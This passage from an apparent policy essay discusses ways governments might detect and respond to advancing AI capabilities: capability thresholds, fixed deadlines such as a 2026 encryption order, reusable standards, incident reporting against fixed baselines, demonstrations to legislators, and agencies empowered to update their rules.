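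Liu's experiments give some reason to expect that officials will notice a model crossing a capability threshold more readily than a rising score. We have hardly any evidence on whether such thresholds work as law, because governments have barely tried them. The closest American example is the secret cyber tests in the Trump administration's voluntary framework. A threshold also needs an agreed consequence. People had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for decades, but nobody had agreed what a government would do once AI proved it. Someone also has to test models before release, or a company could cross the threshold without outsiders knowing.

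Deadlines are a cruder trigger that requires no test. Matishak and Martin report that President Trump's June 2026 order on encryption gave agencies until 2030 and 2031 to protect their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. Those dates applied however fast quantum computers or AI improved. The deadlines ensured that work was under way by December, but they had assumed slower progress, and the NSA now wanted its networks to move sooner.

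The encryption case is also good evidence for preparing solutions early. The government had been publishing quantum-resistant standards since 2024, mainly because of the threat from quantum computers. When AI created a similar danger, the NSA could tell people what to install without first doing years of research. Having a replacement ready seems to have mattered more than forecasting the threat correctly. The EU's 2021 draft served a similar purpose for legislation, though a technical standard is easier to reuse than a statute because standards aren't election issues.

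Incident reports like those in aviation could help officials notice slow change. Moore's results suggest that an agency should compare each year's incidents with a fixed baseline, like the 1981–1990 average in the weather study. If it compares them only with the year before, a steady rise will look normal. Incident reports would still not cover dangerous models that have not yet caused harm. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

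Demonstrations let officials see a capability before the public can. Altman's dinner with House members in 2023 was one, and the AI companies' private warnings about encryption did much the same for specialists. No published experiment seems to have tested whether demonstrations change how legislators vote. Researchers could easily run one by showing a new system to a random half of legislators' offices and comparing what the two halves did over the following year. In the heat study, people noticed the record days without changing their minds about the climate, so seeing a new capability may not change officials' minds either. Companies also choose what to demonstrate, and a developer that wants lighter rules has little reason to show its most worrying results. A legal duty to disclose those results would be more reliable than voluntary disclosure.

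Giving an agency the power to update its rules would combine several of these ideas. In the worked example, a single window in year 2 scores only 0.2, because only 20 points of preparation exist by then. If legislators use that window to create an agency that can tighten its tests and lower its thresholds as it learns, preparation from the next eight years can count without another window, and the score could approach 1.0. The EU's AI Office has a limited power of this kind. The drawbacks are that legislators approve rules they haven't seen, and that a later government can keep the agency but appoint people who never use its powers.
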